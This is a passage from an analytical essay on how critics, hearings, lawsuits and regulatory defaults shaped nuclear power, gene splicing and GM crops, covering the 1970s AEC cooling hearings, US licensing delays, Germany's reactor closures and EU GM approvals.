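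The critics did not need to do any experiments for this. Kendall said the trouble was that the Oak Ridge scientists "are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates are paid for finding facts, whereas Ford and Kendall mostly gave people who had already found them a chance to speak. This is valuable where an agency or company discourages its employees from speaking, and it costs less than research, but it depends on research that somebody else has done. In this case the AEC had paid for the experiments, and the civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for years.

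The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and adding a limit on their oxidation, which makes the metal brittle. It would also require companies to calculate the effects of the tubes swelling and rupturing, which the critics had stressed. The commissioners adopted essentially these rules in December 1973. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, while *ECCS Integrity Questioned* describes them as small but important.

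It is unclear how much credit the critics deserve for the new limits. The staff said that the 1971 criteria had already anticipated a combined limit on temperature and oxidation, and that experimental data justified the new figures. Regulators might have reached similar numbers without a public fight, though the AEC had been in little hurry to look for them.

The hearing fits the framework's hypothesis about brokers better than its hypotheses about learning between opponents. In their closing statements, three of the four reactor manufacturers still wanted weaker criteria, and Ford and Kendall still held that the AEC had no basis for licensing. The changes came from the regulatory staff, who proposed something neither side wanted, and from Dixy Lee Ray, the marine biologist who became the AEC's chair in 1973. She took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Milton Shaw, whose office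 had diverted money from it, and pressed for a large increase in its funding. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Deployment hardly waited for the evidence. In autumn 1972, with the hearing still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that it had used the national hearing to keep the issue out of individual cases. Critics then asked the AEC to shut down or cut the power of 20 reactors, and ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975), a summary in a law journal, records that a federal court upheld its refusal. Primack and von Hippel worried that utilities would soon depend on so many reactors that even a catastrophe might not close them. In the terms of the break-even rule, withdrawal was becoming slower while the test was still going on. (The later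 effects of opposition on reactor costs and delays are a separate matter.)

The larger tests came too late to inform the first decisions. Engineers in Idaho first simulated a pipe break with nuclear fuel in December 1978 and had completed 43 tests of various accidents by the end of 1982. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the cooling rules in 1988, it reported that the 1973 methods were "highly conservative" and predicted temperatures much higher than real ones would be. The critics were therefore right that the AEC did not know how its safety systems would perform, though they probably overestimated how badly the systems would do. A modest safety margin was a reasonable response to that ignorance, though it later proved larger than necessary.

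An adversarial hearing can also test the hazard that critics have chosen thoroughly and still miss one that later causes an accident. The hearing dealt with large pipe breaks and excluded the causes and likelihood of accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a small leak, and operators misled by their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Afterwards a presidential commission called for more attention to small breaks and human error.

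### Gene splicing, from Asilomar to Cambridge

The dispute over gene splicing began among the scientists who wanted to use it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

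The voluntary pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few kinds of experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach for the work it funded.

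The pause lasted only a few months, too short to measure much of the danger. It gave researchers time to design precautions, and the danger was measured later, under restricted use. The pause was worthwhile under the break-even rule because a microbe that spreads may be impossible to recall, and the wait was short and covered few experiments.

However, Asilomar is weak evidence that opposition is beneficial. Its organisers were eager to get back to work, and they limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out ethics and biological weapons. Bauer also finds that the meeting had little effect on the European public. Organised resistance was much more visible in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, among them Ruth Hubbard and George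 Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause.

In July 1976 the city council halted work at the two highest levels and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents with no stake in the research. The board heard scientists from both sides for several months. In January 1977 it reported that the work could go ahead if laboratories accepted conditions beyond the NIH's, including closer checks on the bacteria, monitoring of laboratory workers' health and a city committee to oversee the research. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in February, about seven months after the halt began. Harvard probably lost less than seven months of research, because it had not yet built its laboratory.

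In the framework's terms, the board was a forum in which neither side could decide the outcome, and its members acted somewhat like brokers. It asked questions that an expert committee might have neglected, such as who would look after the health of laboratory workers. It reached a decision that the city and its universities could accept, although it did not settle the scientific question. No such forum had existed in the reactor hearings, where the AEC chose the hearing board and then made the final decision.

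Later evidence mostly reassured researchers. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had spent over a year engineering a safer strain of *E. coli*, wrote to the NIH in 1977 that he no longer thought the standard laboratory strain dangerous. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the consensus on safety was narrower than it looked, because scientists had agreed mainly that the weakened strain would not cause an epidemic and had paid much less attention to other hazards.

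In the meantime, the guidelines made some research harder. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene under maximum containment, and failed. Scientists working with Genentech succeeded with a gene they had made chemically, which the guidelines did not cover. Fixed precautions can therefore push researchers toward methods the rules don't cover instead of making research safer. But early excess caution was easier to correct because the NIH could loosen its rules without a new law, and it did so within a few years as results came in.

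### Unequal resources, false claims and untestable questions

Ford and Kendall did well against larger opponents, but their position was fragile. In the hearing they describe (Ford and Kendall 1974), sixty citizens' groups faced the AEC's staff, four manufacturers and eighteen utilities before a board of AEC employees. Kendall could seldom attend because he had to teach, and the groups had no power to summon documents or witnesses. They did get more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days to question other parties' witnesses, and the AEC staff estimated it had made over 50,000 pages available. Still, the groups relied heavily on insiders who risked their careers. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post just before the hearing opened, and Haire later lost his job as a manager. A private developer whose employees have signed secrecy agreements would be much harder to question.

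The stronger side's evidence can be useful even when the two sides are unequal. Bonardi, Cadot and Cottier, in *Extremists into Truthtellers*, model a company with a lot at stake and a consumer group with less at stake and views closer to the government's. Both spend too much on producing information, but in some circumstances the company sends the government unbiased information to protect itself against a complete victory for the consumers. Having more opponents is not always better. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) describes research by Kartik, Lee and Suen in which a decision-maker may prefer one biased expert to several, because each expert leaves the work to the others.

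In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, conflicting evidence leaves the status quo in place, so a side that likes the status quo can win by using false claims to make the evidence look conflicting. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that kept the question open, and a 1969 memorandum at one of them, Brown & Williamson, contained the line "doubt is our product". Makers of leaded petrol used similar tactics. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lists industry research of this kind among its examples of rivals who misreport facts to a decision-maker.

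Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, work out when a second biased source helps a decision-maker. In their model, two sources see the same facts, want opposite decisions and face a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. The newcomer restrains the original source but may also mislead. The decision-maker gains if the newcomer's penalty is heavy enough, because the newcomer then distorts less but still restrains the other source. This applies to campaigners as much as to companies, so an opposition group with a scientific reputation to lose is more useful than one whose supporters forgive exaggeration.

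Sanesi and Vaccari also find that a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can learn almost everything from a single source with a stake in the decision, and may do better with one such source than with two. A regulator could come close to this result by making developers prove their case and treating missing data as bad news. Opposition is then most valuable where regulators are trusting, understaffed or, like the AEC, committed to the technology they regulate.

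Some disputes depend on questions that no feasible test can answer. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge during the cooling hearings, called such questions "trans-scientific" in a 1972 essay. His best-known example was the effect of very small doses of radiation. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to find out with reasonable confidence whether a certain low dose raised their mutation rate by half a per cent. Weinberg also considered the chance of a very rare reactor accident trans-scientific. The AEC commissioned a large study to estimate that chance, but critics faulted the study's methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island.

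In the gene-splicing debate, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer worried that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would breach a barrier that evolution had maintained. Experiments that infected mice could not address that worry, because the feared consequences might take generations to appear, in forms nobody could predict. Opponents with such a worry have more reason to ask for a permanent limit than for a delay, and more evidence is unlikely to reduce their disagreement with their adversaries.

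## Delay through hearings, lawsuits and permits: nuclear power

Opponents can slow a technology without proving that it is dangerous, by contesting each step a company must complete before using it. American nuclear power is the best-documented case. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, examined American reactor licensing records and found no rejected licence applications; those that failed did so because electricity companies withdrew them. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that planning, licensing and building a reactor took 10 to 11 years by the late 1970s, up from 6 or 7 a decade earlier. In 1975 and 1976 companies cancelled more reactors than they ordered.

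Supporters of nuclear power blamed opponents for much of the delay, and opponents replied that the extra scrutiny made reactors safer. The studies suggest that opponents directly caused a modest part of the delay and that some of the delay probably did improve reactors. The most expensive disputes, however, were about a plant's location, and they became most serious after the company had built the plant.

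### How objections became expensive

A company needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it loaded fuel. At the permit stage, engineers had completed only about a third of the design. For each approval, staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) reviewed the plant's safety and environmental effects. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing on the permit, and on the operating licence if someone requested a hearing. Anyone with an interest in the case could intervene, becoming a party with the right to question witnesses. Interveners who lost could go to an appeal board, the commissioners and the federal courts.

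These rights were hard to use without money. Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) cites an estimate that full intervention in one permit case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1974, a North Carolina citizens' group without a lawyer agreed to a quick form of hearing and discovered too late that it had given up the right to present its journal articles on radiation.

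The cost of delaying a reactor by a year depends on how much the company has already spent, whereas the break-even rule treated every year of waiting as equally expensive. If a company borrows at 10 per cent, a year's delay costs $2 million in interest when it has spent $20 million on land and designs, and $200 million when it has spent $2 billion on a finished plant. With a finished plant, the company must also get its electricity elsewhere during the delay, often by burning more coal or oil. Delay also exposed plants to new rules, because a company had to meet the regulations in force when it received its construction permit, and the regulator could order further changes during construction.

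Ehrlich estimated that a month's delay to a large reactor due to open in 1987 would cost $8.9 million during licensing or $10.6 million during construction, and that an 18-month delay could add about 7 per cent to the cost of the plant's electricity. More than two-thirds of the licensing figure was inflation, so the real cost of a delay at that stage was considerably smaller.

A single lawsuit could delay many reactors. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission was not complying with the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that required federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions. In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed and ordered the commission to write its own environmental statement for each reactor, instead of relying on the company's, and to consider harms other than radiation, such as warm water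 discharged into rivers. The commission did not appeal, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while it changed its procedures.

Calvert Cliffs eventually received its licence. Benson calculates that construction permits issued before the court's ruling took an average of 14 months to review, compared with 40 months for applications under review at the time and 33 months for later ones. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* quotes the commission blaming delay on the ruling, new environmental laws and the growing number of interventions. But reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the increase.

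### What contested licensing added

Cohen tried to separate the effect of opponents from the effect of when a company applied. She studied 116 reactors whose owners sought permits between 1966 and 1974, and classified the objections in each case. She then compared reactors with and without each type of objection using regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.

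Opponents rarely won changes to a plant. The boards granted major concessions on only 4 per cent of the issues that well-funded interveners raised. Of these four successes, two concerned procedure and two forced companies to install cooling towers. Procedural manoeuvres had no measurable effect on how long a review took. But reviews took about 18 months longer where opponents raised the risk of a severe accident, including issues with emergency cooling systems and earthquakes. Objections about quality control, security and evacuation were associated with a delay of about 12 months.

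The boards had refused to consider any of these severe-accident objections, usually because they challenged a general regulation rather than the particular plant. Cohen argued that the objections still slowed the staff because the regulator had not decided how much risk of a very rare disaster was acceptable. She concluded that Congress would save little time by removing such issues from hearings, because the regulator's uncertainty would remain.

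Cohen estimated that each extra month added about 0.8 per cent to the cost of a plant, so an 18-month delay added about 16 per cent. About two-thirds of her plants were unfinished, and for those she had to rely on the owners' forecasts, which had a poor record. Benson reports that Cohen's published article gives a shorter delay of about 11 months for objections about accidents, which would add about 10 per cent at the same monthly rate. Even this may overstate the opponents' effect, because they had reason to choose plants with doubtful designs or sites, which the staff might have reviewed slowly anyway.

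State governments also intervened. Benson counted the documents that each state filed in a reactor's case. An increase of one standard deviation in filings was associated with an operating-licence review about 9 per cent longer, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Among the 43 reactors that applied from 1975 on, the same increase was associated with a review 31 per cent longer. Left-leaning states intervened more after 1971, which suggests that politics often mattered more than the faults of a particular plant.

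*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental state politics to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, which suggests that these states were not simply expensive places to build. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), Benson contrasts the West, where building times rose, with East Asia, where they stayed fairly short. He attributes part of the difference to how much power local and regional governments have.

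### Falling demand, expensive money and bad management

Ehrlich started with late reactors and asked what had delayed each one. In 24 projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s, licensing overran its 21-month target by 10 months on average. He attributed about six months to safety and environmental questions and about six to public participation. These overlap because interveners often prolonged the staff's work on the same questions.

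The longer delays came after the permit. The table shows Ehrlich's results for 84 reactors under construction in August 1977, with delay measured by how long each company had postponed loading fuel.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of all delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company reconsidered demand for electricity | 7.1 | 27% |
| Difficulty raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
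| Government, including courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accounted for only about two months of delay per reactor. Oil prices had jumped in 1973, customers were using less electricity than companies had forecast, and a capital shortage in 1974 and 1975 made borrowing hard. Ehrlich judged that regulatory reform could not address about two-thirds of the total delay in licensing and construction.

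The companies gave a very different answer. In a survey in *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, utilities attributed half of construction delay, or 15 months, to redesign and rebuilding ordered by the NRC. They had an obvious reason to blame their regulator, but Ehrlich's method could miss some of the NRC's influence, because a company that redesigned a pipe to satisfy a new rule might have reported the lost months as a management problem.

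Opponents could also affect a company's finances outside hearings. In 1976 Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the Union Electric Company then postponed its two Callaway reactors. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2022), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, found that the state commissions that set how much profit a utility may earn on its investments tended to allow a company a lower rate of return after protests near its reactors. Fremeth and colleagues argue that protest leads regulators to examine a company more closely and judge it more harshly. Some of the delay that Ehrlich attributed to finance may therefore have begun with opposition.

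Companies could not count on ending the protests by giving up a reactor. Piazza and Perretti (2020), in *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism*, found that a cancellation was followed by more anti-nuclear protest, because activists stayed mobilised after their victory. A company that expects this has less reason to compromise.

Interest on unfinished plants explains only part of the rise in costs. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a plant as if it were built in one night. These costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its total nuclear capacity. They rose even among plants of the same standard design, which engineers expected to become cheaper to build with practice.

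Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the cost increase for one common reactor design. The federal database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used lists many reasons for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, work that crews had to redo and managers preoccupied with inspections. In one survey, site workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor planning left them waiting for tools and materials or blocked by another crew.

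Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the direct effect of safety rules only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspections and other safety checks that interrupted work on site. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in the years they studied, so the 30 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole reactor.

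The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made these problems worse. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff studied the accident, and then imposed new requirements. Crews installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. But companies had lost interest in new reactors several years before the accident, when demand fell and borrowing became harder. High interest rates in the early 1980s made each month of delay at an unfinished plant more expensive, whoever had caused it.

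### Early objections and late ones

Opponents of a reactor planned at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, objected that the site was close to the San Andreas fault. In 1964 the regulator's staff indicated that they were unlikely to approve it, and the company abandoned the project. It had done little beyond excavation, so withdrawing cost it relatively little.

The company had already begun building two reactors at Diablo Canyon, further down the California coast, when a fault was discovered a few miles offshore. Ehrlich describes a nearly finished reactor waiting for a second review of the earthquake risk. The company strengthened the plant, and in 1981 one of its engineers discovered that it had used the wrong drawings to design some of the earthquake supports. The first reactor did not begin commercial operation until 1985. The delay was very expensive, but it led the company to correct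 real weaknesses.

The disputes at Shoreham, on Long Island, and Seabrook, in New Hampshire, were mainly about evacuation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each reactor, and it expected state and local governments to take part. Suffolk County and New York State refused at Shoreham, arguing that nobody could evacuate Long Island in time. Massachusetts, whose border is close to Seabrook, also refused.

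Seabrook's first reactor was complete in 1986 but did not open until 1990, and its main owner went bankrupt in the meantime. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial service, because its owner agreed in 1989 to close it. The concern about evacuating Long Island was reasonable, but the island had been just as narrow when the company chose the site. Opponents stopped the plant only after the company had invested in it, and customers went on paying for it.

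Ehrlich named two reforms as potentially the most effective: standard reactor designs, and a review of the site before the company applied for a construction permit. Delay cost far less at that early stage, but he also listed drawbacks to early review. It could cost a utility more than $10 million, and a state could still object later. It would also not have helped at Shoreham, because the emergency rules were introduced after construction began, in response to the Three Mile Island accident.

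### Whether slower licensing made reactors safer

Benson tested the claim that delay made reactors safer. American reactor operators must report certain mishaps to the NRC, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety-system failures. He compared the monthly number of reports from 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020, adjusting for features such as age, size and the builders' experience. An operating-licence review that took 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports.

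Reviews completed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling took 21 months on average, and those that began after it took 82. Benson estimates that an increase of that size is associated with 42 per cent fewer reports. The result held in every alternative version of the analysis he presents.

This is the best evidence that slow licensing had a benefit, but it is not strong evidence that opponents produced the benefit. Benson found no link between safety and either the length of the construction-permit review or the number of documents that states filed. He suspects that states objected mainly because of location and politics, so their objections did little to improve the design.

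The length of an operating-licence review is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because reviews continued while companies were still building. The review of Watts Bar in Tennessee was extraordinarily long because the company had suspended construction. A company that slows down for lack of money or customers may also have more time to find mistakes. The reports mostly concern minor events, so fewer reports need not mean a smaller chance of a disaster.

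Delay therefore seems to have improved plants mainly when engineers used the time to examine a fault that the company could still correct, as with the emergency cooling rules and the earthquake work at Diablo Canyon. The cooling rules applied to every reactor, so their effect would not show up in Benson's comparison between reactors, which may understate how useful opposition was. Late fights over evacuation, months lost to falling demand and interest on idle plants raised costs without making reactors noticeably safer. The 18-month halt after the Calvert Cliffs ruling is harder to judge. The ruling forced the regulator to consider environmental damage, which it should have done anyway, and most of the delay came from the regulator having to catch up.

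### Chernobyl and the reactors that companies did not build

Opponents of a technology may include its competitors. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), examines whether fossil-fuel interests exploited the 1986 explosion at the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. Growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed worldwide after the accident, mostly in democracies.

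In the United States, Makarin and colleagues matched campaign donations with votes in Congress. Fossil-fuel companies donated more after Chernobyl, and members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that did not exist before the accident. Newspapers that already carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles afterwards. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, even compared with other Labour members. They did not speak more about other public safety issues, which suggests that they were protecting coal jobs.

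Comparing the same member of Congress over time rules out some other explanations, but donors may also have given more to members who were already turning against nuclear power. The evidence fits the advocacy coalition framework, which distinguishes groups with an economic stake from groups with a cause. Companies with something to sell can strengthen a coalition whose other members joined out of fear or principle.

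Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. They caution against taking the figure literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents avoided by building fewer reactors. They also find that companies kept older reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors are more likely to have accidents. Blocking new reactors may therefore have increased the risk of accidents at existing ones.

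The American figure probably overstates Chernobyl's effect. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, so openings would have dwindled after 1986 even without the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats it as one factor among several. The comparison also depends on an assumption about how many reactors companies would otherwise have built, and rising construction costs had already made many of those reactors unattractive.

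### What Germany's closures cost

Germany allows a firmer estimate because its reactors already existed. An anti-nuclear movement had been active there since the 1970s, and a government that included the Green Party passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it reversed the extension, closed eight of 17 reactors almost immediately and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. In the framework's terms, an external shock gave an established coalition an opportunity to change policy. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

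Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Electricity prices also rose. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an article about an earlier draft in the industry publication World Nuclear News, describes the increase as a gain for most producers and a loss for consumers.

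That draft's total was higher, at about $12 billion a year. According to its summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), more than 70 per cent of this came from 1,100 additional deaths a year, which implies a value of nearly $8 million for each death avoided. Air pollution mostly shortens the lives of people who are old or already ill, so counting years of life instead of deaths would give a lower cost.

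The closures also removed the risk of an accident. If a severe accident would cost €200 billion, then to justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, closing the reactors would have to prevent an accident with a yearly probability of 1.5 to 4 per cent, or one every 25 to 67 years in Germany alone. Power stations worldwide have had three reactor meltdowns in about 70 years. If an accident in such a crowded country cost €1 trillion, the required probability would fall to 0.3 to 0.8 per cent a year. That is still high for well-run reactors, but a cautious person might not dismiss it.

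Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Defenders of the closures can reply that this calculation leaves out the political support the phase-out helped build for wind and solar power. But Germany could have built the same wind and solar plants and closed coal plants first. The opposition succeeded in closing the reactors, and most of the resulting harm came from the plants that ran in their place.

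### American licensing up to 2026

The NRC changed its procedure in 1989 so that a company could apply for one combined licence to build and operate a reactor. Opponents now have to raise most objections before construction, when delay is cheaper. Two projects that used the new system were each meant to add two reactors to an existing plant. The owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

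Neither project faced a fight over an operating licence like those at Shoreham and Seabrook. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews on the two sites placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. American reactors can evidently become extremely expensive even when opponents do little to delay them.

Politicians have since turned back towards nuclear power, partly because data centres are raising demand for electricity. Congress told the NRC in 2024 to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That July the NRC cleared important obstacles to reviving the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut in 2022. No American company had restarted a reactor after retiring it. Environmental groups offered little resistance, according to Broadband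 Breakfast's *Nuclear Power Resurges, Absent a Strong Environmentalist Response*. The owner of Three Mile Island is also preparing to restart the reactor there that did not melt down.

Companies will need public acceptance for decades, and it may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, argues that sustained public confidence is essential for siting and building reactors, and that people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with secrecy and with too few people making the decisions. A fixed deadline for NRC decisions could help if the NRC has been slow to answer questions it already knows how to answer. It would not speed up construction, and it could do harm if a company submits an incomplete design, because the NRC would have to refuse the application or approve it with doubts unresolved. Opponents could then raise those doubts again after the company had spent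 its money.

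## Who gains from a stalemate: GM crops, supersonic flight and leaded petrol

Opponents could stop the Shoreham reactor just by prolonging the dispute over evacuation, because a finished plant earns nothing until it has permission to run. If American law had let companies run reactors until somebody proved them dangerous, Shoreham would have generated electricity during the same dispute.

A stalemate between coalitions can either delay a technology or leave it in use without safeguards, depending on the default rule, which determines what happens when nobody makes a decision. Reactors, medicines and GM crops usually stay off the market until an official approves them, so deadlock delays them. Most other products are legal until a legislature or regulator restricts them, as are new AI models in the United States for the most part, so deadlock lets people keep using them without safeguards.

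In the example behind the break-even rule, keeping the product off the market for a year gives up an expected benefit of 8 and avoids an expected harm of 12, so a deadlock that forbids it gains 4 a year and a deadlock that permits it loses 4. If research then lowers the chance of harm from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 9.5 and the expected harm falls to 3, so the deadlock that forbids the product now loses 6.5 a year. Nobody can act on the new evidence in a stalemate, so a default that was right at the start can become wrong, and the losses add up until someone breaks the deadlock.

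The default also affects how coalitions behave. The side that favours it has little reason to negotiate or to settle doubts about the evidence, and a company is more willing to pay for safety tests if it can't sell its product without them.

### GM crops in Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting DNA, often from another species, into a plant. Most commercial varieties tolerate a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Since 1990 European law has required official consent before anyone releases such a plant. Campaign groups and Green politicians questioned the technology in the 1980s, but few people had heard of it and governments took little notice.

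That changed within about three years. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and American GM soya reached European ports the same year. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The disease had shown that officials could be badly wrong when they called food safe, though neither it nor Dolly had anything to do with the safety of GM food. Newspaper coverage of GM crops grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

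The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied offices of Monsanto, the American seed company, and others took their clothes off at a United Nations food summit. But their coalition was broad, including consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations as well as environmentalists. Green parties also sat in several national governments. Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big retailers and manufacturers had followed by the spring of 1999. Shoppers lost very little, because the early GM foods were barely cheaper than ordinary ones and tasted no better.

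From 1997 several governments banned GM crops that the European Union (EU) had already approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Each approval needed a qualified majority (a large majority of votes, weighted roughly by population), so 26 of the 87 votes were enough to block it. The five countries held 30. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel upheld a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina that the halt had caused undue delay.

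Britain used part of this time to study how the crops affected wildlife. Its government agreed with the industry to hold back commercial planting while researchers grew weedkiller-tolerant crops beside conventional ones, on about 60 fields for each crop. They reported in 2003 that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, seeds, bees and butterflies than the conventional fields. GM maize fields had more, though mainly because farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. These were useful results about a real hazard, which came from how farmers would spray the crops and not from eating them.

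Other opponents made evidence harder to gather by destroying trial plots, sometimes secretly, to make experiments more expensive. Guarding one British trial of GM wheat cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because of these attacks. When a coalition demands more evidence while destroying the experiments, the test in the break-even rule takes longer without becoming more informative.

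Approvals resumed under a procedure that still often ends in deadlock. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the crop, the European Commission proposes a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. The states need a qualified majority to accept or reject a proposal, which since 2014 has meant at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. They have repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority either way on GM crops. The decision then goes back to the Commission, which may approve the crop on its own authority.

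The Commission has regularly done so for imports. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, and the main exporting countries grow mostly GM varieties. A refusal would raise the price of feed within months and probably bring another trade complaint. Shoppers seldom notice, because EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed.

Applications to grow GM crops have fared much worse. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 to European farmers. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, but they fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission could have approved it and didn't. No powerful group was waiting for the decision, since farmers could keep planting conventional maize and only the seed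 companies stood to lose much. When governments were split in this way, the outcome depended on whether the Commission was willing to use its power to approve, which it did for GM feed but not for GM seed.

In 2015 the EU allowed national governments to ban the cultivation of GM crops on their own territory without proving a hazard, and more than half of them did. In 2018 European farmers planted about 120,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all in Spain and all of a single insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares.

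Whether Europe waited too long depends on the crop. Large reviews have found no harm to people who eat GM food. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had cut the quantity of pesticides used by 37 per cent and raised yields by 22 per cent on average. The pesticide reductions came mainly from insect-resistant varieties, and farmers in poor countries gained most. Weedkiller-tolerant crops have a weaker record. They can harm farmland wildlife, and American farmers' heavy reliance on one weedkiller has bred resistant weeds. A long wait was therefore easier to justify for weedkiller-tolerant crops than for insect-resistant ones, but opponents in Europe fought nearly all GM crops in the same way.

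### A new law for gene editing

Breeders can now change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, without adding DNA from an unrelated species. CRISPR, the best-known method, dates from 2012. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants from these newer methods fell under the GM law of 2001. Older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations stayed exempt because they had a long safety record. The ruling put a new technology under rules shaped by an older dispute. Approval under those rules can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, a trade-press article.

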